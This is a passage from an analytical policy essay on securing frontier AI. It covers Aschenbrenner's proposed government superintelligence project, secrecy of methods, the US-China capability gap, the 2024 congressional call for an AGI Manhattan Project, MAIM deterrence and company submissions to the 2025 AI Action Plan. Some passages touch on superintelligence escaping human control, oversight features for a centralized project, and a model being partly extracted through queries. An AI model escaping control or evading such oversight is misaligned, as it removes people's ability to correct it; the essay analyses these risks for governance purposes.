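Aschenbrenner expected civilian uses of superintelligence to follow once the danger had passed, while military uses would stay with the state. The government had likewise kept nuclear weapons for itself while private companies built nuclear power stations, and Boeing had used what it learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

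Besides secrecy, Aschenbrenner had other reasons for wanting the government in charge, which would hold even if secrecy proved impossible. He thought that a chief executive with sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that elected governments at least had centuries of practice controlling armies. He also thought that competing companies could not agree to slow down for safety when it mattered. His project would involve Congress and perhaps have Senate-confirmed leaders, unlike the wartime project, which was hidden from most of Congress.

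Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting the project rather than recommending it. But the chapter also recommends it. He writes that the country will need the project, calls it the only sane option, and argues that if it is coming anyway, it should start early because the security programme takes years. He is not confident that officials would do the job well. In the early years of the atomic programme, officials gave Enrico Fermi, one of its leading physicists, only $6,000 for his research, and Leo Szilard believed that their slowness delayed the bomb by at least a year.

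### What a slowdown would buy

Aschenbrenner argues that the most obvious objection to these security measures, that they slow research, makes sense for one company but not for the country. If security slows a company by 10%, after a year it is 1.2 months behind competitors that did not adopt the measures, and it may lose customers to them. If every American company accepts the same slowdown, none falls behind another, and the country protects its lead over China. He writes that keeping "90%-speed" progress as a national edge is clearly better than keeping none of the edge because spies have stolen everything.

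The 10% is his illustration and not a measurement. The two percentages also describe different things, since the 90% is a speed and the 0% is a lead. To compare them, we can measure the lead in months of progress at the laboratories' full speed. Suppose that a rival would move at that speed by its own efforts, and that secrecy stops it from taking anything. An American lead of *L* months then shrinks to *L* − *sT* after *T* months, where *s* is the slowdown. Over two years this gives:

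| Lead at the start | Lead after two years, 10% slowdown | Lead after two years, 30% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21.6 months | 16.8 months |
| 12 months | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 4 months | 1.6 months | rival ahead by 3.2 months |

If spies steal everything at once, as Aschenbrenner feared, the lead without secrecy is zero in every row. Secrecy is therefore well worth a small slowdown when the lead is long, and even more so against a slower rival. If the rival moves at 80% of full American speed, a 12-month lead grows to 14.4 months despite the slowdown.

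Secrecy looks best when the alternative is total theft. If rivals would have obtained only some of the secrets, its value depends on how much progress it denies them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A 10% slowdown would set US research back 2.4 months over two years, so secrecy must deny rivals more than 2.4 months of progress to be worthwhile. If it fails completely, the United States loses the lead anyway and has also done 2.4 months less research.

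The loss would probably exceed 10% under anything like Aschenbrenner's full list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade the protection of methods on five levels, parallel to RAND's levels for weights, and the top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They expect the constraints to become noticeable at the third level and to reshape how organizations work at the fourth and fifth. Companies would also lose any researchers who could not get a clearance.

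Aschenbrenner also argued that tightening security gradually would disrupt laboratories less than a sudden crackdown. He expected the government to demand extreme security eventually, and thought laboratories that had already practised it would lose less time. This seems to be a good reason to practise only if the government does eventually make that demand.

Aschenbrenner's point about competition does not by itself justify a government project. A law that held every company to the same security standard would solve the competition problem, and compulsory rules are only the third step on the scale. His case for a project also depends on the separate claim that no private company could meet the standard required.

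### Can methods stay secret?

The calculation above assumes that secrecy works and that rivals cannot get the same methods another way. RAND's 2026 report gives the most detailed evidence on whether secrecy works. The researchers consulted 20 specialists and identified 44 ways to steal or leak a method, including six they had not needed to consider for weights. These include drawing a researcher out in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, and they worried most about human sources rather than hacking.

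More valuable methods are also not much easier to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, which was one of the most important ideas in the field and is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code are harder to steal.

They do not consider the task hopeless, and their main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing the work so that few people know a whole method. This resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of watching the few dozen people who need the details. But many methods are useless until engineers across the company apply them, and any of those engineers can then change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may protect specific information but do not stop general expertise from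 spreading as people move between employers.

Secrecy also depends on rivals failing on their own, as Aschenbrenner's best historical example shows. In 1940 Szilard and others persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The Germans had no published figure to check against and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed their bomb project.

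Historians have questioned how much Fermi's silence mattered. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognized that impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement, and army officials still preferred heavy water because pure graphite looked too expensive. Even in Aschenbrenner's version, the silence was valuable only because Bothe got the answer wrong, since it would not have delayed a rival who had measured graphite correctly.

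AI companies have sometimes quickly matched a rival's unpublished advance. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as part of the next breakthrough, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained this way, without publishing the recipe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several tests, and published a description of how it had trained the model. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on o1's outputs, a practice called distillation. The public evidence doesn't show how much DeepSeek worked out for itself and how much it copied, and we can't rule out that it also had stolen information. But a SCIF would not have prevented independent work or distillation. Once o1 was on sale, everyone also knew that the approach worked, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models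 as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

Nevo was just as doubtful about keeping a model secret while customers use it. He told AI Frontiers that nobody knows how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders cannot extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. Researchers have recovered part of an OpenAI model using only queries. Aschenbrenner's project could avoid this risk by selling nothing to the public until the danger had passed, but it would then need government money to replace the lost sales.

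Two papers from 2025 were cautious about state secrecy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that governments may need to restrict the publication of dangerous methods, and says that securing them is probably more neglected than securing model weights. But it leaves open which legal precedents, such as "born secret" rules, apply and what protection would cost. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* is more hostile. It describes the regulation of ideas as extremely difficult and open to abuse, and would keep classification for very narrow, dangerous areas. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect a much broader category, general methods for making AI more capable.

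### Years ahead, or four months

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead of foreign ones by default, but feared they would squander the lead. He also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download, to trail the frontier by "a couple years".

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI compared the models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

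At the rate of improvement Aschenbrenner used, a four-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much computing power, far less than the 10 to 100 times he hoped for. A 10% slowdown would also use up more than half of that lead in two years (bottom row of the table above).

The Chinese companies behind these models show little sign of lacking efficient methods. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth as much computing power to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the two models score within two points of each other. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot's model came out more than five months later and may have benefited from distillation. Still, we would not expect this result if American methods gave an advantage equal to having ten times as many chips.

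The four-month figure probably understates the American lead somewhat, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests and companies may have stronger unreleased models. The gap is also wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Open-weight models are only a rough stand-in for Chinese ones, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some open-weight models are American. None of these corrections would bring the estimated lead close to two years.

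Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that he predicted the short gap, since he warned that leaked methods were the likeliest way for China to stay competitive. The gap's length doesn't show whether he is right, because theft, recruitment, distillation and independent research would all shorten it. If the gap is short because of theft, tighter secrecy could bring back a long lead. If Chinese researchers mostly work things out themselves or learn from American models' outputs, secrecy would slow the Americans and leave the gap about where it was. There is public evidence of distillation and original Chinese research, but nobody has publicly traced a leading Chinese model to methods stolen from inside an American laboratory. Successful theft would be hard to detect, so this doesn't settle the matter, but I would not build a national programme on the assumption that theft is the main reason the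 gap is short.

### Doubts about the timetable and the form

Kannegieter (2024), in the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticizes the urgency of Aschenbrenner's case. He argues that leaders who believe a contest for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, including nationalizing laboratories, limiting foreign researchers and banning some large models. He recalls the red scares of the Cold War and the domino theory that helped lead the United States into Vietnam. With ten more years, he adds, researchers could make progress on safety and governments could build some trust. He also notes that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same predictions.

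Some of Kannegieter's technical evidence is now out of date. He argued that language models could not reason, citing a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model had scored 43% by July 2024, against a human average of 84%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98%. Aschenbrenner was closer to the truth about the pace of progress than this part of the critique allowed. But the warning about false urgency does not depend on the puzzles, and rapid progress does not make secrecy easier, since it leaves less time for security work that Aschenbrenner himself expected to take years.

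Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, question the form of the project. Writing for Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, they predict a "soft nationalization" in which the government gains control gradually, through many separate measures, and takes full ownership only as a last resort. Several of the companies involved are worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI laboratories are integrated with the rest of their business, so a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance. Officials also tend to credit private competition for the American lead. If inspections, board seats, contracts and security rules can address its security concerns, the government has little reason to go further.

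They list thirteen groups of such measures. Several would restrict information, for example by requiring clearances for key researchers, limiting their travel, placing export controls on research, or classifying certain research. They cite stealth aircraft technology as a precedent for classification. In one scenario, set in 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons, and the US government responds with clearances, export controls on research and government seats on company boards. The government buys a company outright and keeps the technology for itself only in a scenario set in 2035, in which a biotechnology start-up's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses. They present these as illustrations and do not recommend any of the measures.

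Cheng and Katzke disagree with Aschenbrenner less than it first appears. They treat his project as a prediction of full nationalization, but he expected contracts and a joint venture, which would fit among their measures. They differ mainly over whether the government will bring the leading laboratories together in one guarded effort, and whether it will do so suddenly. "Soft nationalization" covers anything from a government contract to near-total control, so almost any future short of complete inaction could confirm that prediction, while Aschenbrenner's forecast is easier to prove wrong.

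By October 2026 the government had not merged the companies or moved their researchers to a secure site. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic early that year had, however, made nationalization a matter of public debate, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Aschenbrenner's window for starting the project runs to 2028.

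## A congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project, 2024

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government project to build superintelligence, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a similar project to Congress. The USCC, which Congress created in 2000, studies how economic ties with China affect American national security, and it can only advise. The leaders of both parties choose its twelve members. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, ten of which the members considered the most important. An AGI project comes first among the ten, and all twelve members voted for the report.

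### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It named two tools.

The first was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually approves spending one year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government can't be sure it will still be paid in year three. A multiyear contract removes much of that risk, and the company can borrow against it.

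The other was a "DX Rating" from the secretary of defense for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can put its orders ahead of a supplier's other business, and DX is the highest priority. In 2007 the Pentagon gave this rating to the armoured trucks that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs. If AI chips had it, a manufacturer that could not fill every order would have to supply the project before its commercial customers.

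The commission gave no budget, lead agency, site or date. Its definition of the goal, AGI, is also confused. It describes systems that match or exceed people in every kind of thinking and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first half of the definition and fail the second, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the day the report appeared. Officials running the project would have struggled to say when they had reached their goal, unlike those on the wartime project, whose goal anyone could recognize. *Two Loops*, a research paper by the commission's staff from March 2026, still refers to the definition.

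### The evidence for a race

The USCC chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), gives a detailed account of Chinese industrial policy, much of it reassuring for Americans. The commission found the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Engineers and industry insiders had told the New York Times that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years or more. Some analysts, however, thought two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 by certain measures in June 2024.

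The chapter also contains reasons for concern. The share of the world's most elite AI researchers who worked in China rose from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded over eight months in 2020, 119 appeared directly related to AI. These figures are decent evidence that China takes AI seriously and is improving, but they don't show that it was trying to build AGI. Lovely found that the few mentions of AGI in the 793-page report were all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

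Commissioner Jacob Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", according to Martina and Tong (2024). Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military. He did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Lovely disputed the claim by citing China's 2017 national AI plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030 but describes ordinary industrial growth. The plan is weak evidence about 2024, because it predates large language models and a secret programme would be unlikely to appear in a public plan. The commissioners also receive classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published. But they were asking Congress for a wartime effort, and their public case for it gave no evidence that China was racing towards AGI.

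Commissioner Michael Kuiken made a better argument. He told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues and warned them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it was further ahead than they had thought. This argument for taking precautions doesn't require proof that China is racing. DeepSeek's R1, released two months after the report, seemed to support him. But it is better evidence that Chinese companies can catch up quickly than that Beijing was running a crash programme, because a Chinese hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek's work and the company published the model's weights.

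*Two Loops*, a later paper by the commission's staff, argues that open models let Chinese manufacturers use AI with less computing power, and that their factories then produce data nobody else has. China could build an advantage this way even if American controls on training hardware succeed. An American project that reached AGI first would do little to counter this advantage unless AGI were powerful enough to make all other advantages irrelevant. Kuiken seems to have believed it would be roughly that powerful, since he called it critical for the United States to be the first mover.

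### Did the commission want secrecy?

The recommendation doesn't mention secrecy or call for classification, security clearances, guarded weights or a closed site. The chapter comes closest when it warns that open models let Chinese companies study and build on American technology. The commission observed that the United States had no policy framework for this, but did not propose one. A separate recommendation would bar investors based in China from board seats and information rights in strategic technology companies, partly to reduce espionage. It would not restrict what the companies themselves publish.

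Some readers inferred secrecy from the name. The Washington Times (2024) said the proposal was modeled on the "secret World War II-era crash project". Others emphasized collaboration with industry. Reuters, as carried by ThePrint, described the Manhattan Project as a large collaboration between the government and the private sector, and Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, also described the proposal as a public-private partnership. Lovely repeated a remark from X that it was telling the commission hadn't called it an "Apollo Project".

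Kuiken told Axios that the space race, Apollo and the Manhattan Project "were all contracts with industry", and that the AGI project would also have to contract with AI companies. He added that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Apollo was one of the US government's most public programmes, with launches on live television. If both programmes would serve equally well as models, the name "Manhattan Project" stood for money and urgency, and secrecy was incidental.

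The commission left the contract terms to officials, so secrecy could still have come through the contracts, as it would have in Aschenbrenner's joint venture. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's. If the government held the finished system, officials would probably classify the weights.

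The proposal is therefore hard to place on the five-step scale. The government would set the goal and pay for the work, as in a state-run project, but it would not necessarily control who did the work or where. The commission left out even the compulsory security rules of the third step, so a programme run as written could have spent enormous sums on systems that were no better protected than before.

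### What Congress and the government did

Congress did not create the programme, and two AI measures it passed in 2025 fell far short of what the commission wanted. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, lawmakers were mostly occupied with a large tax and spending bill. The version that became law in July included $150 million for the national laboratories to prepare scientific data and build AI models with industry. The annual defence act, signed in December, required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

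The new administration liked the commission's urgency but showed little interest in the Manhattan Project it had proposed. Trump chose Helberg for a senior economic post at the State Department in December 2024. In January 2025, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion of private money in data centres. Commissioner Randall Schriver told Axios that the administration wanted to "unleash" the country's companies, and that he worried more about complacency than a lack of regulation.

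AI companies had reasons to welcome talk of a race, whatever they thought of a government programme. According to Lovely, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank the week before the report came out that the country faced a "compute gap". Lovely compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, although it had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The commission's proposal would have given leading AI companies long contracts and priority access to scarce equipment without imposing new duties. Companies might have been less receptive to a version that restricted whom they could hire and sell to.

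On 24 November 2025, a year after the commission's call, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which it calls "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy was to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers would train AI models for science and run automated experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

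Genesis differs from the project the commission proposed. The order doesn't set AGI as a goal or give the department control over companies' frontier research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which went on developing and selling their own models.

The order limits the platform's openness by requiring it to meet classification, supply chain and cybersecurity standards and requiring officials to vet outside users. As with o3 at Los Alamos, the secrecy applies to the government's data and networks, while the companies' models remain commercial products.

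### Would rivals let it finish?

The best-known criticism of the commission's idea came from people who share its worries about China. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect superintelligence either to give its owner a decisive military advantage or to escape everyone's control. A rival state would find either outcome intolerable, so if it saw the United States getting close, it would try to stop it, first by spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

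An openly declared Manhattan Project would be about the worst move in such a standoff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang picture a compound in the American desert, full of chips and researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. Satellites could see it, missiles could reach it, and the government would have announced its purpose. They think it unrealistic to expect China to wait quietly for the result.

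The compound is their addition, since the commission described no site and might have been content with contracts for existing data centres. Companies' largest data centres are also visible from space and would make equally good targets, so the argument counts against any race for superintelligence, not only a state-run one. But a state project would make the intention to race explicit. A rival can believe that a company's data centre is there to sell chatbots, but that is harder to believe once Congress has voted to race.

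Sabotage may also be less likely than "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests. An attack in the United States would risk war with a nuclear power, and leaders would have to order it without knowing how close the project was to succeeding. Much of the progress in AI comes from better methods, which satellites can't detect. A government could also spread training over many sites, or defend one site heavily. These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM already works as reliably as nuclear deterrence, though even a 20% chance of an attack by a rival would be a serious objection to the project.

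Hendrycks and his co-authors nevertheless want much better protection for model weights. They treat weights, like fissile material and dangerous pathogens, as things to keep away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who can't be deterred in the way a state can. This fits awkwardly with deterrence by sabotage, which depends on rivals being able to see what is happening inside each other's projects. Security strong enough to stop China's best spies would leave Beijing uncertain about its rivals' progress, and a frightened government might attack because of that uncertainty. Their position is consistent only if security keeps out criminals and terrorists while still letting leading states monitor the projects, perhaps through agreed inspections. This is much weaker than the protection Aschenbrenner wanted, and on their view the weakness is partly deliberate.

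### One project or several

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* two weeks after the commission's report. Its researchers found it very unclear whether merging the Western AGI projects would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad.

The best argument for merging is that it would end the race between American companies, so the project could pause for safety tests without falling behind a domestic rival. But the Chinese government might take the merger as the start of a national race and speed up, and American leaders might then feel less able to pause than the companies had. Aschenbrenner would reply that a long lead, protected by good security, makes pausing possible, but that argument is much weaker if the lead is now only a few months.

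Forethought's researchers worried most about concentration of power. If several companies have similar systems, customers can switch between them, and no company can easily use its AI against everyone else. The government can also regulate them from outside. A single project would have no Western competitor, and the officials who should be overseeing it would be its owners or main customers. Secrecy would make this worse, because courts, journalists and most of Congress couldn't see what the project was doing.

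The best reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that an elected government is safer in sole command of superintelligence than a private chief executive. He is right if one company is far ahead of the rest. But if several companies stay close together, as they have so far, the alternative to a government project is a group of rivals under a government that is separate from all of them, and I think that is clearly safer.

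A single project should have its clearest advantage in security, because several companies give a thief several chances. If four companies hold equally valuable secrets and a foreign intelligence service has an independent 10% chance of stealing from each, its chance of stealing from at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A single project with the same 10% risk would face less than a third of that. For the four companies together to match it, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 2.6%.

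Forethought's researchers gave several reasons the real advantage might be smaller. A merged project might use nearly as many people and machines as the separate companies did, so there would be almost as much to guard. It would also attract larger and earlier attacks, because a spy service could concentrate on one target. In the example above, the fortress loses its advantage if that extra effort raises its risk from 10% to 34%. A successful theft would also yield more, because the project would have pooled every company's best ideas. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos even though it was a fortress of this kind.

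The government could also give several companies the same security help it would give a single project. This would cost more, and some companies would implement the security badly. If help and compulsory rules can get companies to the necessary level of security, the extra protection of a single guarded project doesn't seem worth the concentration of power. If only a military site could keep out a determined state, as Aschenbrenner believed, each company would need one, and merging them would start to look sensible.

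### What a single project would need

The commission said nothing about how to run its project safely. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, tries to fill this gap. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. After interviewing experts in AI safety and governance, she proposed seven features:

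- rules that make technical staff report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders;
- thresholds at which work must stop, with both staff and leaders able to call an emergency pause;
- a board of technical experts with legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or block new training runs;
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe;
- a division that tracks foreign projects and plans for crises, including the theft of the weights;
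- research into ways of verifying an international agreement to limit AI;
- limits on how far AI systems may take over the project's own research.

Her reporting rules are the most detailed. Staff would report at fixed intervals, perhaps quarterly. They would also report whenever they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount or a model showed an ability on an agreed list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

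Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to stop racing and negotiate with their rivals if the evidence shows that nobody could control the system they are building. This would be very hard for a programme that Congress had "dedicated to racing". Its leaders would have to tell the lawmakers who paid for it that it should stop, and much of their evidence might be classified.

She points out that the government might not need to buy any companies to get a monopoly. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept certain contracts. A broad reading might allow the government to take so many AI chips for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The commission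 asked only for priority, but an administration that wanted a single project could start with the same law.

Several of her safeguards would replace checks that secrecy removes. A worried researcher in a classified project could go to prison for talking to a journalist. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes stronger legal protection for whistleblowers and a formal channel for dissent, in which a surrogate argues the researcher's case and keeps them anonymous. She insists that the channel be able to resolve complaints as well as record them. Anonymity would be hard to preserve if the project also split its work into small compartments, as Aschenbrenner and the RAND researchers recommend, because only a few people would know enough to make a given complaint.

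## What companies and institutes asked of the 2025 AI Action Plan

Less than three months after the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project, the new Trump administration asked the public what its AI policy should be. An executive order of 23 January 2025 had given the president's advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy requested comments on 6 February and accepted them until 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, archived 10,068 replies on its page *Comments Received in Response to*.

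The replies show what companies were willing to ask for in public, which may not be everything they wanted. The administration had said that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, which did little to encourage proposals for classification. OpenAI, Google and most of the institutes declared that their replies contained no confidential information. A company that had evidence of a theft, or wanted the government to take over guarding its research, would more likely have said so in a meeting than in a public reply.

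### What the laboratories did not ask for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied. None asked the government to classify its model weights or research, and none proposed nationalization or a state-run project. Neither did the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its joint reply is only three pages long and probably leaves out whatever the members disagreed about, so it is weak evidence of what Meta, Microsoft or Amazon wanted individually.

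The companies described AI in terms that could have led to a request for government secrecy. In its reply of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) urged the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset" and predicted that systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive in late 2026 or 2027. A week later OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2025), warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that the American lead was narrowing. The companies used these fears to argue for government help, whereas Aschenbrenner had drawn on similar ones to predict a guarded government project.

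The companies' business explains much of the difference. OpenAI had more than 400 million users, and it could not have kept serving them with a classified model. Clearance rules would also have made hiring harder. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked officials to use existing immigration powers to help companies recruit foreign AI experts, few of whom could have obtained a security clearance.

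OpenAI came closest to asking for secret weights when it proposed that the government pay for custom models "trained on classified datasets". These models would do work that had no commercial market, such as analysing satellite images or "classified nuclear tasks". Officials would almost certainly have to classify the weights of such a model, as they would if Los Alamos trained its copy of o3 on weapons data, but OpenAI could keep selling the ordinary version.

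Google asked the government to make it easier for security agencies, and the organizations working with them, to use unclassified commercial computing and storage. Google is one of the largest sellers of these services. It also asked the government to release more data that companies could use to train AI.

### Clearances and secret warnings

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted better access to classified government information. OpenAI's Lehane asked for "tools and classified threat intelligence" to help companies deal with dangers such as Chinese economic espionage. Anthropic wanted "classified and unclassified communication channels" between the laboratories and the intelligence agencies. It also asked the agencies to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority.

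An intelligence agency might learn, for example, that a foreign service is trying to recruit someone on a particular research team. The warning could be classified because it would reveal how the agency found out. Only someone at the company with a clearance can then receive it, and they can't repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who may include the team's own manager. Agencies often get around this by writing an unclassified version that leaves out the source. This is a good reason to ask for both classified and unclassified channels, as Anthropic did.

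Anthropic also asked the government to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals". OpenAI asked for faster facility clearances, which allow a company, rather than a person, to hold classified information. Officials first check who owns and influences the company, and its senior managers need their own clearances. Lehane said the process could take a year or longer. Google asked for "expanded threat sharing" but not for either kind of clearance.

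OpenAI suggested that a facility clearance could also help a company qualify for faster approval to sell cloud software to federal agencies. It said approval then took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent.

A cleared company would still own its commercial research and decide whom to tell about it. However, the existing classification order covers work that the government commissions, so each classified contract would bring some of a laboratory's work under the order. Aschenbrenner expected his project to grow out of defence contracts in much this way. OpenAI did not ask for such a project, but the clearances and secure rooms would already be in place if a government later wanted one.

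### Tests that companies may not see

All three companies wanted the government to test frontier models. They said government scientists can write harder and more realistic tests because they know things about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that no company is allowed to know. The Frontier Model Forum asked for "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts" and suggested a testing facility at Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories.

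Such a test may have to be secret even though the model remains an ordinary product, because a question about a real weapon design, together with the correct answer, could contain Restricted Data. The government would therefore run the model on a classified computer and might be able to tell the company only that the model had failed, without revealing the questions. Anthropic asked the government to make sure it had "classified cloud and on-premises computing infrastructure" for this work.

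The companies disagreed about whether testing should stay voluntary. OpenAI wanted it to be "purely voluntary and optional" and to take place on the "secure premises of federal agencies". Google also proposed voluntary tests, and hoped other countries would accept the results so that companies would not have to repeat them in each one. Anthropic thought developers "should be required" to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to judge that evidence.

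They also disagreed about disclosure. Anthropic wanted companies to tell the government more about how they develop, test and secure their models. Google asked officials to oppose any compulsory disclosure that would reveal trade secrets or give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. Google has a point about the roadmap, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. But a company could use the same argument to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether its concern was security or reputation. Confidential disclosure to the government would avoid most of the danger Google described.

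### Who would set the security standard

Anthropic gave the fullest account of why the government should be concerned with a laboratory's security. American export controls are meant to keep advanced chips from China. Training a model takes months of computation on such chips, so a thief who copies its weights gets the benefit of hardware he was not allowed to buy. Anthropic argued that the theft of a single frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime".

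The argument is right about training but leaves out the computing power needed to run the model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) cites an estimate that AI companies use 60 to 80% of their computing power to serve their models to users. A thief wouldn't have to train the model but would still need chips to run it, and a great many to serve millions of people or run thousands of copies for research. Export controls would therefore limit what the thief could do with a stolen model, though a few copies would be enough for some dangerous uses, such as planning cyberattacks.

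Anthropic wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to develop "next-generation cyber and physical security standards" for the machines that train and run AI. It also suggested using government purchasing to reward companies that met higher standards, and asked for a study of stricter requirements that "may become appropriate" for AI systems able to act on their own. Companies could decline to meet the standards, but they would lose some government sales.

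The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group in San Francisco, proposed that NIST write more demanding standards, equivalent to RAND's two strictest levels, SL4 and SL5, and covering "algorithms and training data" as well as weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked for no specific protection for algorithmic secrets, although Aschenbrenner had considered these the more urgent problem. The omission may be deliberate, since standards for protecting methods would have to govern what researchers say to each other and where they may work next.

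Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy agreed with Aschenbrenner that foreign states might be more than any company could handle alone, and that only governments have the necessary powers and intelligence. But they wanted the government to serve the companies. They proposed classified briefings for developers and asked the government to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, like electricity or banking. The Department of Homeland Security would then be responsible for helping the sector protect itself, but the designation alone would not oblige companies to meet a standard.

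OpenAI wanted companies that joined its voluntary partnership to be exempt, in return, from state laws on "frontier model security". Lehane cited California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024, as an example. Among other things, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against theft and tampering. OpenAI said it objected to a patchwork of state laws, and it counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures in 2025. It did not propose a federal security rule to replace the state ones.

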